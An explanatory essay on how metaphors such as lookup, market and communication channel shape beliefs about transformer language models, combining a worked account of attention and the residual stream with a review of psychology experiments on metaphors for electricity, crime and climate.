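# How metaphors for the inside of transformers shape beliefs about AI

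## What is a transformer, and what does a metaphor for it do?

A transformer is a kind of neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers that training adjusts. Vaswani and colleagues published the design in 2017, originally for translation, and the language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini descend from it. These models take a stretch of text and compute a probability for every possible next piece. Almost everyone who explains how they do this uses comparisons. Engineers speak of attention, neurons and memory, and journalists also speak of thoughts. Readers bring to each of these words their beliefs about the thing it first named, and only some of those beliefs are true of transformers. Working out which ones are true requires a description of the computation that uses as few comparisons as possible.

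### One sentence through the network

Suppose the text so far is "The keys to the cabinet". A good continuation is "are", because the subject is "keys", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. We can only guess what any particular layer would do with this sentence, but the operations are standard, and *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes them in full.

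The program first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Here each of the five words can count as one token. The network then replaces each token with a list of numbers, called a vector, from a table with one row for every vocabulary entry. In Gaperon, the model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), each vector has 4,096 numbers. The same token always gets the same row, so at this point the vector for "cabinet" does not depend on "keys". The vectors must also reflect word order. In the version the statistician Cosma Shalizi describes in *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (2023), the network adds a second vector that depends only on the token's position.

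The vectors then go through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Gaperon, and each layer has two parts. One is attention, the only operation that moves information from one position to another. For "cabinet", an attention head computes a query vector from the current vector of "cabinet" and a key vector from each of the five tokens. The better a key matches the query, the higher that token's score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head also computes a value vector from each token and uses the weights to average the five values. If "keys" gets a large weight, the average consists largely of the value from "keys", which might encode that the noun is plural. A token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. Several heads run in parallel, and the layer adds their outputs to the vector for "cabinet". Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in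 *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that a head does two separable things. Its queries and keys determine where information comes from, and its value computation determines what gets moved.

The other part, the feed-forward layer, processes each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long, applies a simple non-linear function to each number, and multiplies by another matrix to return to the original length. The layer adds this result to the vector too. Perhaps this layer uses the information that a subject is plural to make plural verbs more likely.

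So each layer changes a token's vector only by addition:

> new vector = old vector + attention output + feed-forward output

Researchers call the running total the residual stream. After Gaperon's 32 layers, the vector at "cabinet" is its starting value plus 64 additions. A layer can cancel something already in the stream by adding its negative, and Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some parts of trained models do this. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the same equation, but goes a little too far when it concludes that the additive structure preserves information from layer to layer.

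The final step uses only the vector at the last position, because only that vector can contain information from all five tokens. The network multiplies it by one more matrix to get a score for every entry in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If training went well, "are" gets a high probability. A separate procedure picks a token, usually with some randomness, and appends it to the text. Then the whole computation runs again on six tokens.

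### What engineers choose and what training finds

The numbers in this account are either parameters or activations. Parameters make up the table of token vectors and all the matrices, and they stay the same for every input once training has ended. Activations are everything the network computes for a particular text, so changing "keys" to "key" changes the activations but not the parameters. Engineers often call parameters "weights", which can be confusing because the weights that attention computes are activations. The difference between parameters and activations matters whenever someone claims that a model "holds" a piece of information, because a fact in the parameters is there for every user, while one in the activations lasts no longer than the text at hand.

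Engineers choose the number of layers and heads, the length of the vectors, the vocabulary, and the rule for scoring predictions during training. They do not write the parameters, which start as random values. Training adjusts them, over a vast amount of text, to make the token that actually came next more probable. Companies then usually train the model further, towards other targets. The design therefore lets a head compare tokens but does not determine what it compares them for.

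Elhage and colleagues analyzed very small transformers, with one or two attention layers and no feed-forward layers, when GPT-3 already had 96 layers. In the two-layer models they found induction heads. When the current token has already occurred earlier in the text, an induction head raises the probability of whatever followed it last time. No one programmed this procedure into the models, and the one-layer models, built from the same parts, never developed it. An architecture diagram is therefore weak evidence about what a trained model does, whether people use it to play down the model's abilities or to play them up.

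### How a metaphor carries inferences

An explanatory metaphor explains an unfamiliar thing, the target, through a familiar one, the source. *Structure-Mapping* (Gentner, 1983), which calls the source the "base", gives the standard psychological account of how this works. A listener matches objects in the source with objects in the target, then applies statements about the source to the target. The listener tends to keep relations between objects and drop most attributes of individual objects. For example, "a battery is like a reservoir" works because both store energy and release it to drive something else, whether or not they have the same shape.

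Not every relation carries over, though. The sun is both more massive and hotter than a planet, but when Rutherford's analogy compares the atom to the solar system, the difference in mass carries over to the nucleus and the electron and the difference in temperature does not. Gentner attributes this to mass being part of a connected system with force, distance and orbit, where changing one relation changes the others, while temperature is outside that system. People prefer to map connected systems, a tendency Gentner calls systematicity.

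After matching parts of two systems, a listener fills in the gaps. Anything connected to the matched part in the source that has no counterpart yet in the target becomes a candidate inference. *The shift from metaphor to analogy in Western science* (Gentner and Jeziorski, 1993) takes its model case from the physicist Sadi Carnot, who in 1824 compared a heat engine to a waterfall. The temperature difference corresponded to the height of the fall and the quantity of heat to the quantity of water, and in both systems the power depended on the two together. For water, power is exactly proportional to height. Carnot asked whether the same held for heat, wrote that nobody knew, and promised to look into it. The comparison produced a good question even though Carnot's contemporaries wrongly believed that heat was a fluid.

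Ordinary listeners are seldom careful about which parts of a metaphor they apply. The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson argued in 1980 that much everyday thought relies on metaphors, which map one thing onto another. *How Metaphors Guide, Teach and Popularize Science* (Beger and Smith, 2020) argues that these mappings are always partial, and that an audience may carry over the wrong part. A student who learns that electricity flows like water may then reason about how thick electricity is. According to *Metaphor and theory change* (Boyd, 1993), the philosopher Max Black held that a metaphor applies a whole system of common beliefs about its source (here, water) to its target (electricity), with no definite list of intended similarities. If Black was right, a speaker's own understanding of a metaphor doesn't limit what other people take from it.

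Surface likeness does little to make an analogy sound, but it strongly affects which analogies come to mind. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) reports an experiment in which people had to argue a case by analogy and could draw on popular films they had seen. When a film resembled the case on the surface, 70% used it, compared with 30% when only the underlying structure matched. A program that writes fluent sentences resembles a person on the surface more than almost any earlier machine did. This may partly explain why people so readily compare such programs to minds, but how readily a comparison comes to mind is not evidence that it fits.

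### Lessons, names and equivalences

People use the word "metaphor" for at least three things when they talk about transformers, and an objection to one often does not apply to the others.

A teaching comparison is a temporary aid. Someone who compares the residual stream to a shared whiteboard knows the comparison is not literal, says so if asked, and expects learners to stop using it once they understand the equation.

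A technical name may have started as a comparison and then become a standard term. In *The Career of Metaphor*, Bowdle and Gentner (2005) describe how people first understand a phrase by comparing two concrete things. With enough use, the word gains a more abstract sense, which people apply directly, as when "blueprint" came to mean anything that provides a plan. "Neuron" has such a sense in a transformer. Ferrando and colleagues define it as a value that comes out of the non-linear function in a feed-forward layer, with no reference to biology. "Attention" also has a technical sense, as the name of an operation. Specialists no longer notice the comparison in these terms, but Beger and Smith note that a metaphor that is dead to experts can be fresh to newcomers, who will interpret the term through its original meaning.

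LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* that terms such as "agent" and "hallucination" have both a narrow definition and an everyday human sense, so a speaker can benefit from the human sense and fall back on the definition when somebody objects. They call this strategic whether or not anyone intends to mislead, because the effect is foreseeable. They support their argument with conceptual analysis and examples of usage. Experiments would be needed to show how much audiences infer from such words.

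A formal equivalence is much stronger than either, because the same mathematics describes both sides. Engineers have predicted the stresses in a twisted structure by measuring water in a system of pipes, since the two obey matching equations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) treats such inferences as logically conclusive within the limits of the idealisation. In transformers, attention is a form of kernel smoothing, a statistical method that Nadaraya and Watson independently proposed in 1964. It estimates an unknown value by averaging known ones, with more weight on the more similar cases. Tsai and colleagues published this connection in 2019, and Shalizi later showed it too.

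Even an equivalence supports only the conclusions that follow from the equations, and how much a large system built from the operation can do is not one of them. Shalizi rejects outright the deflationary reading of "It's just kernel smoothing", pointing out that able people worked on kernel methods for years without producing anything like a modern language model. Equivalent calculations can also suggest different pictures. The 2017 design joins the outputs of all heads end to end and multiplies the result by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues give each head its own smaller matrix and add up the products. The results are identical, but the first description suggests a single block and the second a set of independent parts.

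### Four questions for every metaphor

Later sections put the same four questions to each comparison:

1. Which relations carry over from the source to the transformer?
2. Which relations fail?
3. What does the metaphor predict that someone could check?
4. What will a listener infer about capability (what the model can do) and about agency (whether it pursues aims of its own)?

The first three questions follow an old division. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits the economist John Maynard Keynes with the terms "positive analogy" for known similarities, "negative analogy" for known differences, and "neutral analogy" for points not yet settled. The philosopher Mary Hesse later built an influential account of scientific models on similar lines. The remaining question is about audiences, and it has two parts because a single phrase can lead someone to overrate a model's agency and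 underrate its capability.

Elhage and colleagues, for example, call the residual stream a "communication channel" because it does no processing itself and all layers pass results through it. The metaphor fits well in two ways, since any later layer can use what an early layer adds, and capacity is limited by the vector's fixed length. It fails in other ways, because a message normally leaves the channel when it arrives, whereas a layer's contribution stays in the sum until something cancels it. Layers also don't address their output to any particular recipient.

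The comparison also predicts that a crowded stream should need some way of freeing space. Elhage and colleagues estimate that halfway through a 50-layer model, the neurons in the layers so far outnumber the stream's dimensions by about a hundred to one. They found neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions, as deletion would require. They called these findings hints and added that the deletion might be conditional, in which case it could serve some purpose other than freeing space. The prediction has some support but remains open.

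To listeners, "communication channel" implies almost nothing about how capable a model is, but it does imply parties with something to say to each other. An engineer who knows that the whole arrangement is a sum probably won't picture layers talking to each other, but a newspaper reader who sees the phrase without the equation might.

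## Do metaphors change what people understand and believe about science?

A newspaper reader may take a phrase like "communication channel" literally, or may repeat it without concluding anything from it, as people say that the sun rises without believing that it moves. Psychologists have studied which of these happens with metaphors for electricity, crime and the climate, and their results give some idea of what to expect for AI.

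### Electricity as water or as a crowd

Gentner and Gentner (1983), in *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds*, asked whether an analogy generates people's conclusions about electricity or only supplies words for conclusions they reached in some other way. How people talk about electricity can't settle this, because someone who says that it "flows" will probably also mention "pressure" in either case. So Gentner and Gentner looked for questions that nobody could answer from vocabulary alone.

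They started with a circuit of one battery, which drives the current, and one resistor, which impedes it. Then they added a second battery or a second resistor, either in series (one after the other) or in parallel (side by side), and asked how the current would change. People most often pictured electricity as water in pipes or as a crowd moving through passages, and the two pictures suggest different answers:

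| Addition to the circuit | Actual current | Flowing water | Moving crowd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battery in series | Higher | Stacked tanks, more pressure: higher | More pushing: higher |
| Battery in parallel | Same | Tanks at one level, same pressure: same | No clear counterpart |
| Resistor in series | Lower | Two obstacles: lower | Two gates in a row: lower |
| Resistor in parallel | Higher | Two obstacles: lower (wrong) | Two gates side by side: higher |

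Reasoning from how real water flows would give the right answer in the last row, since two narrow pipes side by side carry more than one. People go wrong because they think of a narrow pipe as an obstacle, and two obstacles sound worse than one. One interviewee made this mistake, but when the experimenter suggested imagining a crowd instead, the interviewee quickly worked out that two gates would let twice as many people through.

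Gentner and Gentner gave the four problems to 36 high school and college students who knew little physics, then asked how they had pictured electricity. They analyzed only the 15 students who had kept to one picture throughout. Seven had pictured water and understood how water behaves, and eight had pictured a crowd. The water group did better on batteries than on resistors, and the crowd group did the reverse. Gentner and Gentner report this pattern as significant at the 5% level, meaning that chance alone would produce a pattern this strong less than one time in twenty. However, their test statistic, 4.53, falls slightly short of the usual cutoff of 4.67.

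This is the most convincing kind of result, because the metaphor predicts a particular error. One group does well on batteries and badly on resistors, and the other does the opposite. An analogy that merely made the lesson livelier or distracted people could raise or lower their scores overall, but it wouldn't produce this pattern. But there were only 15 students, and because they chose their own pictures, the two groups may have differed in other ways.

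To deal with the problem of choice, Gentner and Gentner ran a second experiment in which they taught 18 students one picture each, from a single page: water driven by a pump, water driven by a raised tank, or a crowd of mice urged on by a loudspeaker. With parallel resistors, 93% of the mouse group's answers put the current at least as high as in the simple circuit, compared with 63% in the two water groups. The correct answer is "higher". On a task that required that answer, the mouse group scored 71% and the water groups 50% and 40%, but the difference was not significant.

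Gentner and Gentner predicted that the tank group would excel at parallel batteries, but it did not, and on one of the two tasks the mouse group beat it. They then checked how well the students understood tanks and found that the tank group had answered only 35% of those questions correctly. In later interviews, people often said that water rushes out of its source and weakens as it goes round, and they made the same mistake about electric current. The students may therefore have reasoned from water, but from false beliefs about it. This explanation is plausible, though Gentner and Gentner offered it only after their prediction had failed. People could also make both mistakes because they vaguely believe that things weaken as they travel, without drawing any analogy between water and current.

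A comparable test for transformers needs a question for which a metaphor leads to a definite wrong answer. For example, someone who thinks of the residual stream as a channel might expect a layer's output to disappear once a later layer reads it. If readers who learned the metaphor made this mistake more often than readers who learned the equation, the metaphor would be the likely cause.

### Crime as a beast or a virus

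Opinions are harder to study in this way, because there is no right answer to check them against. In the best-known attempt, *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) had 485 students read a paragraph about rising crime in an invented city called Addison. Half read that crime was a wild beast preying on the city, and half read that it was a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same crime figures. The students then said what Addison should do. In the beast group, 74% mainly proposed enforcement, such as more police or harsher penalties, compared with 56% in the virus group. The others proposed social reforms, such as better schools.

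Thibodeau and Boroditsky had reason to expect this direction because they had asked other people how to deal with a real beast or a real virus in a city. Those people wanted to hunt down the beast, but to find the source of the virus and stop it spreading. Only 3% of the students named the metaphor as the most influential part of the text, while the great majority named the statistics.

In further experiments, changing one word in the opening sentence from "beast" to "virus" was enough to produce a gap of 71% to 54%. The gap vanished (64% to 65%) when people instead gave a synonym for "beast" or "virus" and then read a report without either word, so the effect doesn't come from word association alone. In another version, people chose what to investigate before advising the city, and 40% of the beast group picked the police or the prisons, against 22% of the virus group. The metaphor had no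 effect on this choice when it came at the end of the report. Thibodeau and Boroditsky infer that a metaphor works by changing how people interpret what they read after it.

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers could not reproduce the effect in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?* (2014). They followed up a later version of the study, Thibodeau and Boroditsky's *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013), in which readers chose from five listed policies. Steen and colleagues added a control text that began "Crime is a problem". They also removed phrases such as "defense systems have weakened" from half of the texts, because these could fit either a beast or a virus and so might have kept the metaphor going.

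Steen and colleagues ran the experiment once in Dutch, with 253 people, and three times in English, with 259, 252 and 1,026. The metaphor made no difference in any of the four experiments, with or without the supporting phrases. They scored each reader's two preferred policies from 0 (both reform) to 2 (both enforcement), and in the largest experiment the averages were 1.05 for "beast", 1.09 for "virus" and 1.10 for "problem". The smaller experiments had less than a 30% chance of detecting a small effect, so the largest provides most of the evidence.

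Reading about crime did seem to change people's preferences. Two of the experiments also asked for preferences beforehand, and the average rose from 1.16 to 1.44 in one and from 0.75 to 1.15 in the other, whichever text people read. Some of the rise may reflect a change in the question, which first concerned the country's ten biggest cities and then a single city with soaring crime.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015), in *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, blamed the classification of one of the five policies, which combined neighbourhood watch programs with community outreach. Steen and colleagues had counted it as enforcement, as the 2013 study did. On a scale from 0 for reform to 100 for enforcement, people rated it at 59 in 2011, but a new sample rated it at 37 in 2014. Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore counted it as reform, and pooled the comparable part of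 the largest Steen experiment with a new one of their own. In the pooled data, 34.0% of the beast group chose enforcement, against 29.6% of the virus group. Under the old classification, the virus group had chosen enforcement more often in the same data.

The new classification is reasonable, but Thibodeau and Boroditsky adopted it after seeing a null result, and the 2011 rating came from only 35 people. The effect is fragile because it changes direction when one answer moves to another category. To avoid the disputed policy, they also asked 521 people to choose between more street patrols and better education. In the beast group, 61.0% chose patrols, compared with 53.4% in the virus group. Chance alone would produce a gap that wide about 8% of the time. Thibodeau and Boroditsky report 3.9%, but for the slightly different question of whether more than half of all choices matched the metaphor.

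They also objected that the control text, "crime is a problem", isn't a neutral baseline, because people rated it as much less severe than either metaphor (58 out of 100, against nearly 80). The objection is fair, but a poor control can't explain why readers of the beast and virus texts gave Steen and colleagues nearly the same answers.

In 2011, Thibodeau and Boroditsky described the metaphor's effect as larger than the difference in opinion between Democrats and Republicans. By 2015, they estimated the effect at 5 to 7 percentage points, smaller than the 10 to 20 point difference between Republicans and everyone else.

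Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, asked 115 people the original open question. They found the expected difference, but only with a test that counted only effects in the predicted direction, and only after setting aside the quarter of answers that proposed enforcement and reform equally. When they scored the answers exactly as in 2011, the difference was not significant. The beast and virus effect may well be real, but it is probably much smaller than it first appeared.

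### What larger samples show

*Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) combined 91 studies of political messages, with 34,783 participants. Messages with metaphors shifted beliefs and attitudes more than messages without them. The paper cites two earlier reviews, from 2002 and 2018, that reached the same conclusion for a wider range of topics.

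The effect was larger when the metaphor organized the whole message than when it appeared only in particular words. For instance, news coverage can treat an election as a game by reporting who is ahead in the polls, without using any sporting terms. But such coverage also contains different facts from coverage of the candidates' policies, and these differences may explain some of the larger effect.

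These averages show that metaphorical messages persuade people somewhat more than literal ones, possibly because the wording is vivid. That isn't evidence that people reason from the metaphor's source to its target, as the students in the electricity study did when they took two narrow pipes for two obstacles.

How researchers look for effects also matters. *The Effects of Metaphorical Framing on Political Persuasion*, a systematic review from 2017, compared critical analyses of political discourse with studies that measure how people respond to a metaphor. The discourse analyses typically report strong effects in line with the metaphor, while the response studies do so less consistently. The review attributes part of the gap to the more negative and extreme metaphors in the discourse analyses, but the methods may also be responsible. People who judge a striking AI metaphor's effect on the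 public just by reading the metaphor will probably overestimate that effect.

### When an explanation feels clear

Explanatory metaphors are meant mainly to help people understand, and the evidence that they do is less favourable than the evidence that they persuade. In *The differential effects of metaphor on comprehensibility and comprehension of environmental concepts*, Reijnierse, Brugman and Droog (2025) gave 510 British adults a short Wikipedia-style article about the greenhouse effect, the carbon footprint or greenwashing. One version extended the metaphor in the concept's name, for example by comparing adding greenhouse gases to adding insulation to a greenhouse. Another mixed unrelated metaphors, comparing the gases first to a blanket and then to an orchestra in which one instrument drowns out the rest. The third was entirely literal. About half of the text was the same in all three.

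Readers rated how well they had understood the text and then filled in five blanks about the concept:

| Version | Felt understanding (1 to 7) | Correct answers (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| One extended metaphor | 5.44 | 3.08 |
| Mixed metaphors | 5.18 | 3.05 |
| Literal | 5.02 | 3.30 |

The extended metaphor increased readers' sense of understanding by about 0.4 standard deviations compared with the literal text. Readers of the literal text scored highest on the test, but the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Readers who felt they understood more did not score reliably higher.

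The experiment had limits as a test of what metaphors can do. Most participants had a degree, and they already knew a good deal about sustainability, so they may have had little to learn. All three names are themselves metaphors, so even the literal group saw the word "greenhouse". Filling in blanks also requires little more than remembering the text. A metaphor might help people reason about a new case, as the crowd metaphor did with parallel resistors, without helping them recall a missing word.

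Earlier studies that Reijnierse and colleagues review had mixed results. In 2013, Guy and colleagues compared carbon dioxide in the atmosphere to water in a bathtub. Their readers became better at estimating how far emissions must fall to stabilize the carbon dioxide level, although most still got the figure wrong. In 2015, Jaeger and Wiley compared the greenhouse effect to a car parked in the sun, and people who read the comparison did worse on comprehension tests than people who did not. Metaphors can teach readers something, but readers are poor judges of when they have learned from one.

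Finding an explanation of transformers clear is weak evidence of having understood it. A better check is to ask the reader something the explanation didn't state. For example, someone who understands attention as a weighted average should be able to work out that one token's weight falls when another's rises, because the weights sum to one. A reader who has learned only that the model "pays attention to important words" can't work this out, and may not notice the gap.

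False confidence can also affect opinions. Reijnierse and colleagues cite a 2014 survey in which people who thought they knew a lot about climate change saw less risk in it than people who actually did. The survey can't show that the confidence caused the lower estimate, and the error may not run in the same direction for AI.

### What to expect for AI

Changing one word in an article about AI will probably shift readers' opinions by a few percentage points, which is much less than the effect of their existing views. In the two experiments where Steen and colleagues asked people for their policy preferences before reading, those who already preferred an enforcement policy had about 7 and 14 times the odds of choosing one afterward. An experiment needs about 660 readers per wording for an 80% chance of detecting a difference like the one between 61% and 53%. A dramatic effect among 50 readers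 per wording would more likely be luck. A metaphor that organizes a whole explanation could have a larger effect than a single word.

Metaphors should most affect people who know the source well and the target hardly at all. Steen and colleagues suggest that crime may be too familiar a topic for readers to need a metaphor, but transformers are much less familiar. Reijnierse and colleagues likewise cite studies in which metaphors had less effect on people who already knew the subject. But in research on political framing, some studies find the largest effects among people who know little about politics, and others among people who know something about it. False beliefs about the source should carry over too. A person who thinks that human memory works like a video recording will probably expect the same of a model's "memory".

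The effect of years of exposure is much harder to judge. Someone who follows the news may read that AI "thinks" or "learns" hundreds of times, but participants in these experiments read a page or less and answered questions straight away. There are reasons to expect a larger effect over time. Gentner and Gentner got clearer results from pictures students already had than from ones the students had just been taught, and note that people often need time and practice to adopt a new picture. A small effect could also grow if a metaphor leads people to look for information that fits it, as readers' choices about what to investigate in Addison suggest.

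But repetition could also weaken a metaphor, until people use the word without thinking of its source. The public hears many competing metaphors for AI, and in the environmental experiment mixed metaphors did no better than literal text, even at making readers feel that they understood. People can also try AI systems and correct some of what they have read, whereas participants in the crime experiments could not check what they read about Addison. An experiment with a single reading could therefore overstate or understate the long-run effect. To find out which, researchers would have to follow the same people for months or years and record both the metaphors they meet and the mistakes they make.

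## Is attention a lookup, a market or a kind of attending?

Explanations describe attention as looking something up, matching what one token needs with what others supply, or concentrating on part of a text. These metaphors imply different answers even in simple cases, such as what an attention head returns when nothing in the text matches its query. A reader who knows that attention is a weighted average can answer simple questions about it, and one who knows the full formula can be tested on harder ones.

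### The formula, worked by hand

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, write the operation in one line:

> Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Each token's query, key and value are rows in the matrices Q, K and V. The product QKᵀ gives a score for every pair of tokens. Each score is the dot product of one token's query and another's key, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. Softmax then raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total for that query, and the resulting weights multiply the values.

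Dividing by √d, where d is the length of a key, keeps the scores in a useful range. Vaswani and colleagues used keys of 64 numbers, so they divided by 8. If the entries of both vectors were random with a variance of 1, the dot product would have a variance of 64, and scores of 8 or 16 would be common. Differences that large between scores put nearly all the weight on one token, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that this leaves almost no signal for training the model.

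Suppose a head compares one query with three keys and gets 16, 8 and 0, which become 2, 1 and 0 after the division. Real values are vectors, but single numbers are enough to follow the arithmetic:

| Token | Scaled score | e to that power | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 | 10 | 6.652 |
| B | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 | 20 | 4.895 |
| C | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 | 60 | 5.402 |
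| Total | | 11.107 | 1 | | 16.95 |

The head returns about 16.95. Without the division, token A would have received 99.97% of the weight and the output would have been almost exactly 10.

### A lookup that blends and never misses

As far as Shalizi can tell, the words "query", "key" and "value" come from the associative array, a data structure that stores pairs of keys and values. A program submits a query, and the array returns the value whose key exactly matches the query.

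Much of the lookup metaphor fits attention. A head uses keys for matching and values for content, so what makes a token easy to find can differ from the information it supplies. A head can also reach any earlier token in one step, as a database can reach any record. Older recurrent networks had to store all their information about earlier tokens in a fixed-length vector. The textbook chapter *Queries, Keys, and Values* compares a recurrent network that must summarize 1,024 tokens in 768 numbers with one attention layer of GPT-2 small, which keeps about 1.6 million numbers for the same text.

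The chapter also explains why engineers don't use an exact lookup. Take a database with the value 10 under key 2 and the value 20 under key 5. A query of 5 returns 20, but a query of 4 returns nothing, even though 4 is close to 5. Training works by small adjustments, so it can't improve a query if small changes to it don't change the result. A soft lookup scores both keys by their distance from the query and uses those scores to weight an average of the values, so a query of 4 returns about 19.5.

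Because attention is soft, it can return a value that no token has. In the worked example, a dictionary would return 10, 20 or 60, but the head returns 16.95. This blending can be useful. *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate* (Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio, 2014) describes an earlier translation system that used the same kind of weighted average. The paper gives the example of translating "the man" into French, where "the" could become "le", "la", "les" or "l'", depending on the noun. A system that retrieved only "the" would have to guess, but this one gave weight to both English words and correctly produced "l'".

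The head's output is also surprising when nothing matches. Suppose all three scaled scores are −5. Softmax depends only on the differences between scores, so equal scores give each token a third of the weight, and the head returns 30, the plain average. Three scores of +5 would also return 30, so the output doesn't show whether the matches were all excellent or all terrible. This would make a good test question, like those in the electricity studies. A dictionary reports a miss when nothing matches, so a reader who has learned that attention is a lookup should predict that the head returns nothing.

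How closely a head resembles a lookup depends on its scores. If the scores in the example were ten times larger, token A would get 99.995% of the weight and the head would return A's value almost unchanged. If the scores were all equal, the head would return a plain average of the tokens' values. Researchers can measure where a particular head falls between these extremes for a given text.

### Kernel smoothing and the trouble with names

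Kernel smoothing, a similarity-weighted average with the same mathematics as attention, correctly describes both how attention blends values and what it returns when no key stands out. Suppose a statistician uses it to estimate the rent of one flat from the known rents of many others. The new flat is the query, the known flats are the keys, and their rents are the values. If all the known flats are equally similar to the new one, the estimate is the plain average of their rents, just as the head returned 30.

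Shalizi starts from a kernel that measures similarity and is highest when its two inputs are identical, which does not fully carry over to transformers. A transformer computes queries and keys with different learned matrices, so "similarity" means whatever those matrices score highly, and a token need not match itself best. In "The keys to the cabinet", a head can therefore give "cabinet" most of its information from "keys", although the two words are not especially alike.

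Shalizi's complaint about the names comes partly from personal experience. Shalizi read the 2017 paper several times and could follow the mathematics, but didn't understand what attention was supposed to do until some lecture notes made the link to kernel smoothing clear. *Mathematics of LLMs 2026* (2026), an introduction by someone with decades of experience in modelling, statistics and linguistics, similarly objects that linguists do not speak of "keys" and that a token is not a "query". Two experts can't show how common this difficulty is, but both had the training to follow the mathematics and the vocabulary still got in their way. Shalizi considers the names "wishful mnemonics", labels that credit a program with what its designers hope it does, but admits that other people may find the database picture clearer than the statistical one.

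There is a less personal reason to be careful with "query" and "key". Shalizi shows that rotating all of a head's queries and keys in the same way would leave every score and every prediction unchanged. Unlike a key in a database, such as a surname, which anyone can read, a key in a transformer has no fixed meaning until someone also knows how the head computes its queries.

### Does attention need separate keys and values?

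Looking up a name in a phone book is useful only because the name and the number are different. In *Do Transformers Need Three Projections?*, Kayyam, Madan Gopal and Lewis (2026) tested whether attention needs the same separation. They trained language models with 300 million parameters from scratch on about 10 billion tokens, some of which used one matrix to compute two or all three of the query, key and value vectors. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing between, so lower is better. They also trained much smaller transformers to reverse lists of digits.

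| Vectors that share a matrix | Perplexity | Increase | Accuracy at reversing lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.11 | | 52.9% |
| Keys and values | 5.27 | 3.1% | 51.0% |
| Queries and keys | 5.36 | 4.9% | 47.5% |
| All three | 6.41 | 25.4% | 29.5% |

Making keys and values identical did little harm. At 1.2 billion parameters, the increase in perplexity fell to 2.5%. Kayyam and colleagues also report that average accuracy on five standard tests dropped only from 36.4% to 36.0%, but guessing would score about 35%, so the tests can hardly distinguish the two models.

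The phone book comparison therefore overstates how different keys and values have to be. The head still uses the shared vector in two roles, once for matching and once for averaging. It also keeps its output matrix, which can transform the average before the layer adds it to the residual stream. But the experiment rules out, at least for models of this size, the idea that attention depends on storing a separate address and content for each token. Kayyam and colleagues also found that, in ordinary models, the key and value matrices had a similarity of 0.73, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, compared with 0.42 for queries and keys. This is weaker evidence, because rotating the queries and keys together would change these figures without changing the model's output.

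When queries and keys share a matrix, token A's score for token B always equals B's score for A. Kayyam and colleagues conclude that this breaks the directionality that attention needs. But the damage to language models was modest, and they note that these models already have a direction because a token can't draw on later ones.

Direction doesn't quite explain the list results either, because reversing a list is a mutual task in which the first position needs the last digit and the last position needs the first. The geometry of dot products suggests a different obstacle. If each token's query equals its key, two tokens can't both match each other better than they match themselves. The attention weights Kayyam and colleagues plotted fit this account, forming an X in which one line connects each position to its correct partner and the other connects each position to itself.

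"Lookup" suggests a clerk fetching a record, which gives listeners little reason to attribute agency to the model. The word could raise or lower their estimate of its capability, because exact retrieval sounds more reliable than a weighted average, but fetching sounds like less of an achievement than combining information from several places. "Lookup" also suggests a store that existed before the question, but an attention head computes its keys and values from the text being processed. Whether models look up stored facts is a separate question.

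### Matchmaking, market shares and the option to buy nothing

Few people explicitly explain attention as a market. The nearest popular explanation is Lee and Trott's "matchmaking service for words". *Large language models, explained with a minimum of math and jargon* uses the example "John wants his bank to cash the", where the query for "his" might be "I'm seeking: a noun describing a male person" and the key for "John" might be "I am: a noun describing a male person". The network detects the match and moves information from "John" to "his". Teachers often shorten this to what a token seeks and what it offers.

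Unlike "lookup", the matchmaker metaphor conveys that both sides of the comparison come from tokens and that every token has both a query and a key. But attention doesn't pair tokens off the way a matchmaker pairs people. "His" draws on every token up to its own position in some proportion, and "John" can supply any number of later tokens at once. "John" can't draw on "his", because "John" comes first. Lee and Trott remind readers that "it's the network, not the individual words, that performs these steps".

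The market comparison is much closer in the mathematics. Retailers often use the multinomial logit model to predict sales, giving every product a score for its appeal. Ko and Li (2023) give the model's formula, which is softmax, in *Modeling Choice via Self-Attention*. A product's share of customers is e to the power of its score, divided by the sum of the same term for every product on the shelf. Three brands of coffee with scores of 2, 1 and 0 would get 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0% of the customers, the same as the weights in the worked example.

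In the attention formula, the ratio between two tokens' weights depends only on their own scores, so adding or removing a third token doesn't change it. If a fourth token had the same score and value as token A, the two together would take 80% of the weight, up from 67% for A alone. The logit model likewise predicts that two identical coffees on a shop's shelf would together take a larger share of sales than one would alone, although real customers would mostly divide the old share between them. In this case attention behaves like the economists' simplified model rather than a real market.

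Ko and Li studied customers whose opinion of a product depends on the other products beside it. They proved that a network with a single attention head can represent a model of such customers. But their network applies softmax at the end instead of inside the head, so its attention isn't quite the operation that transformers use.

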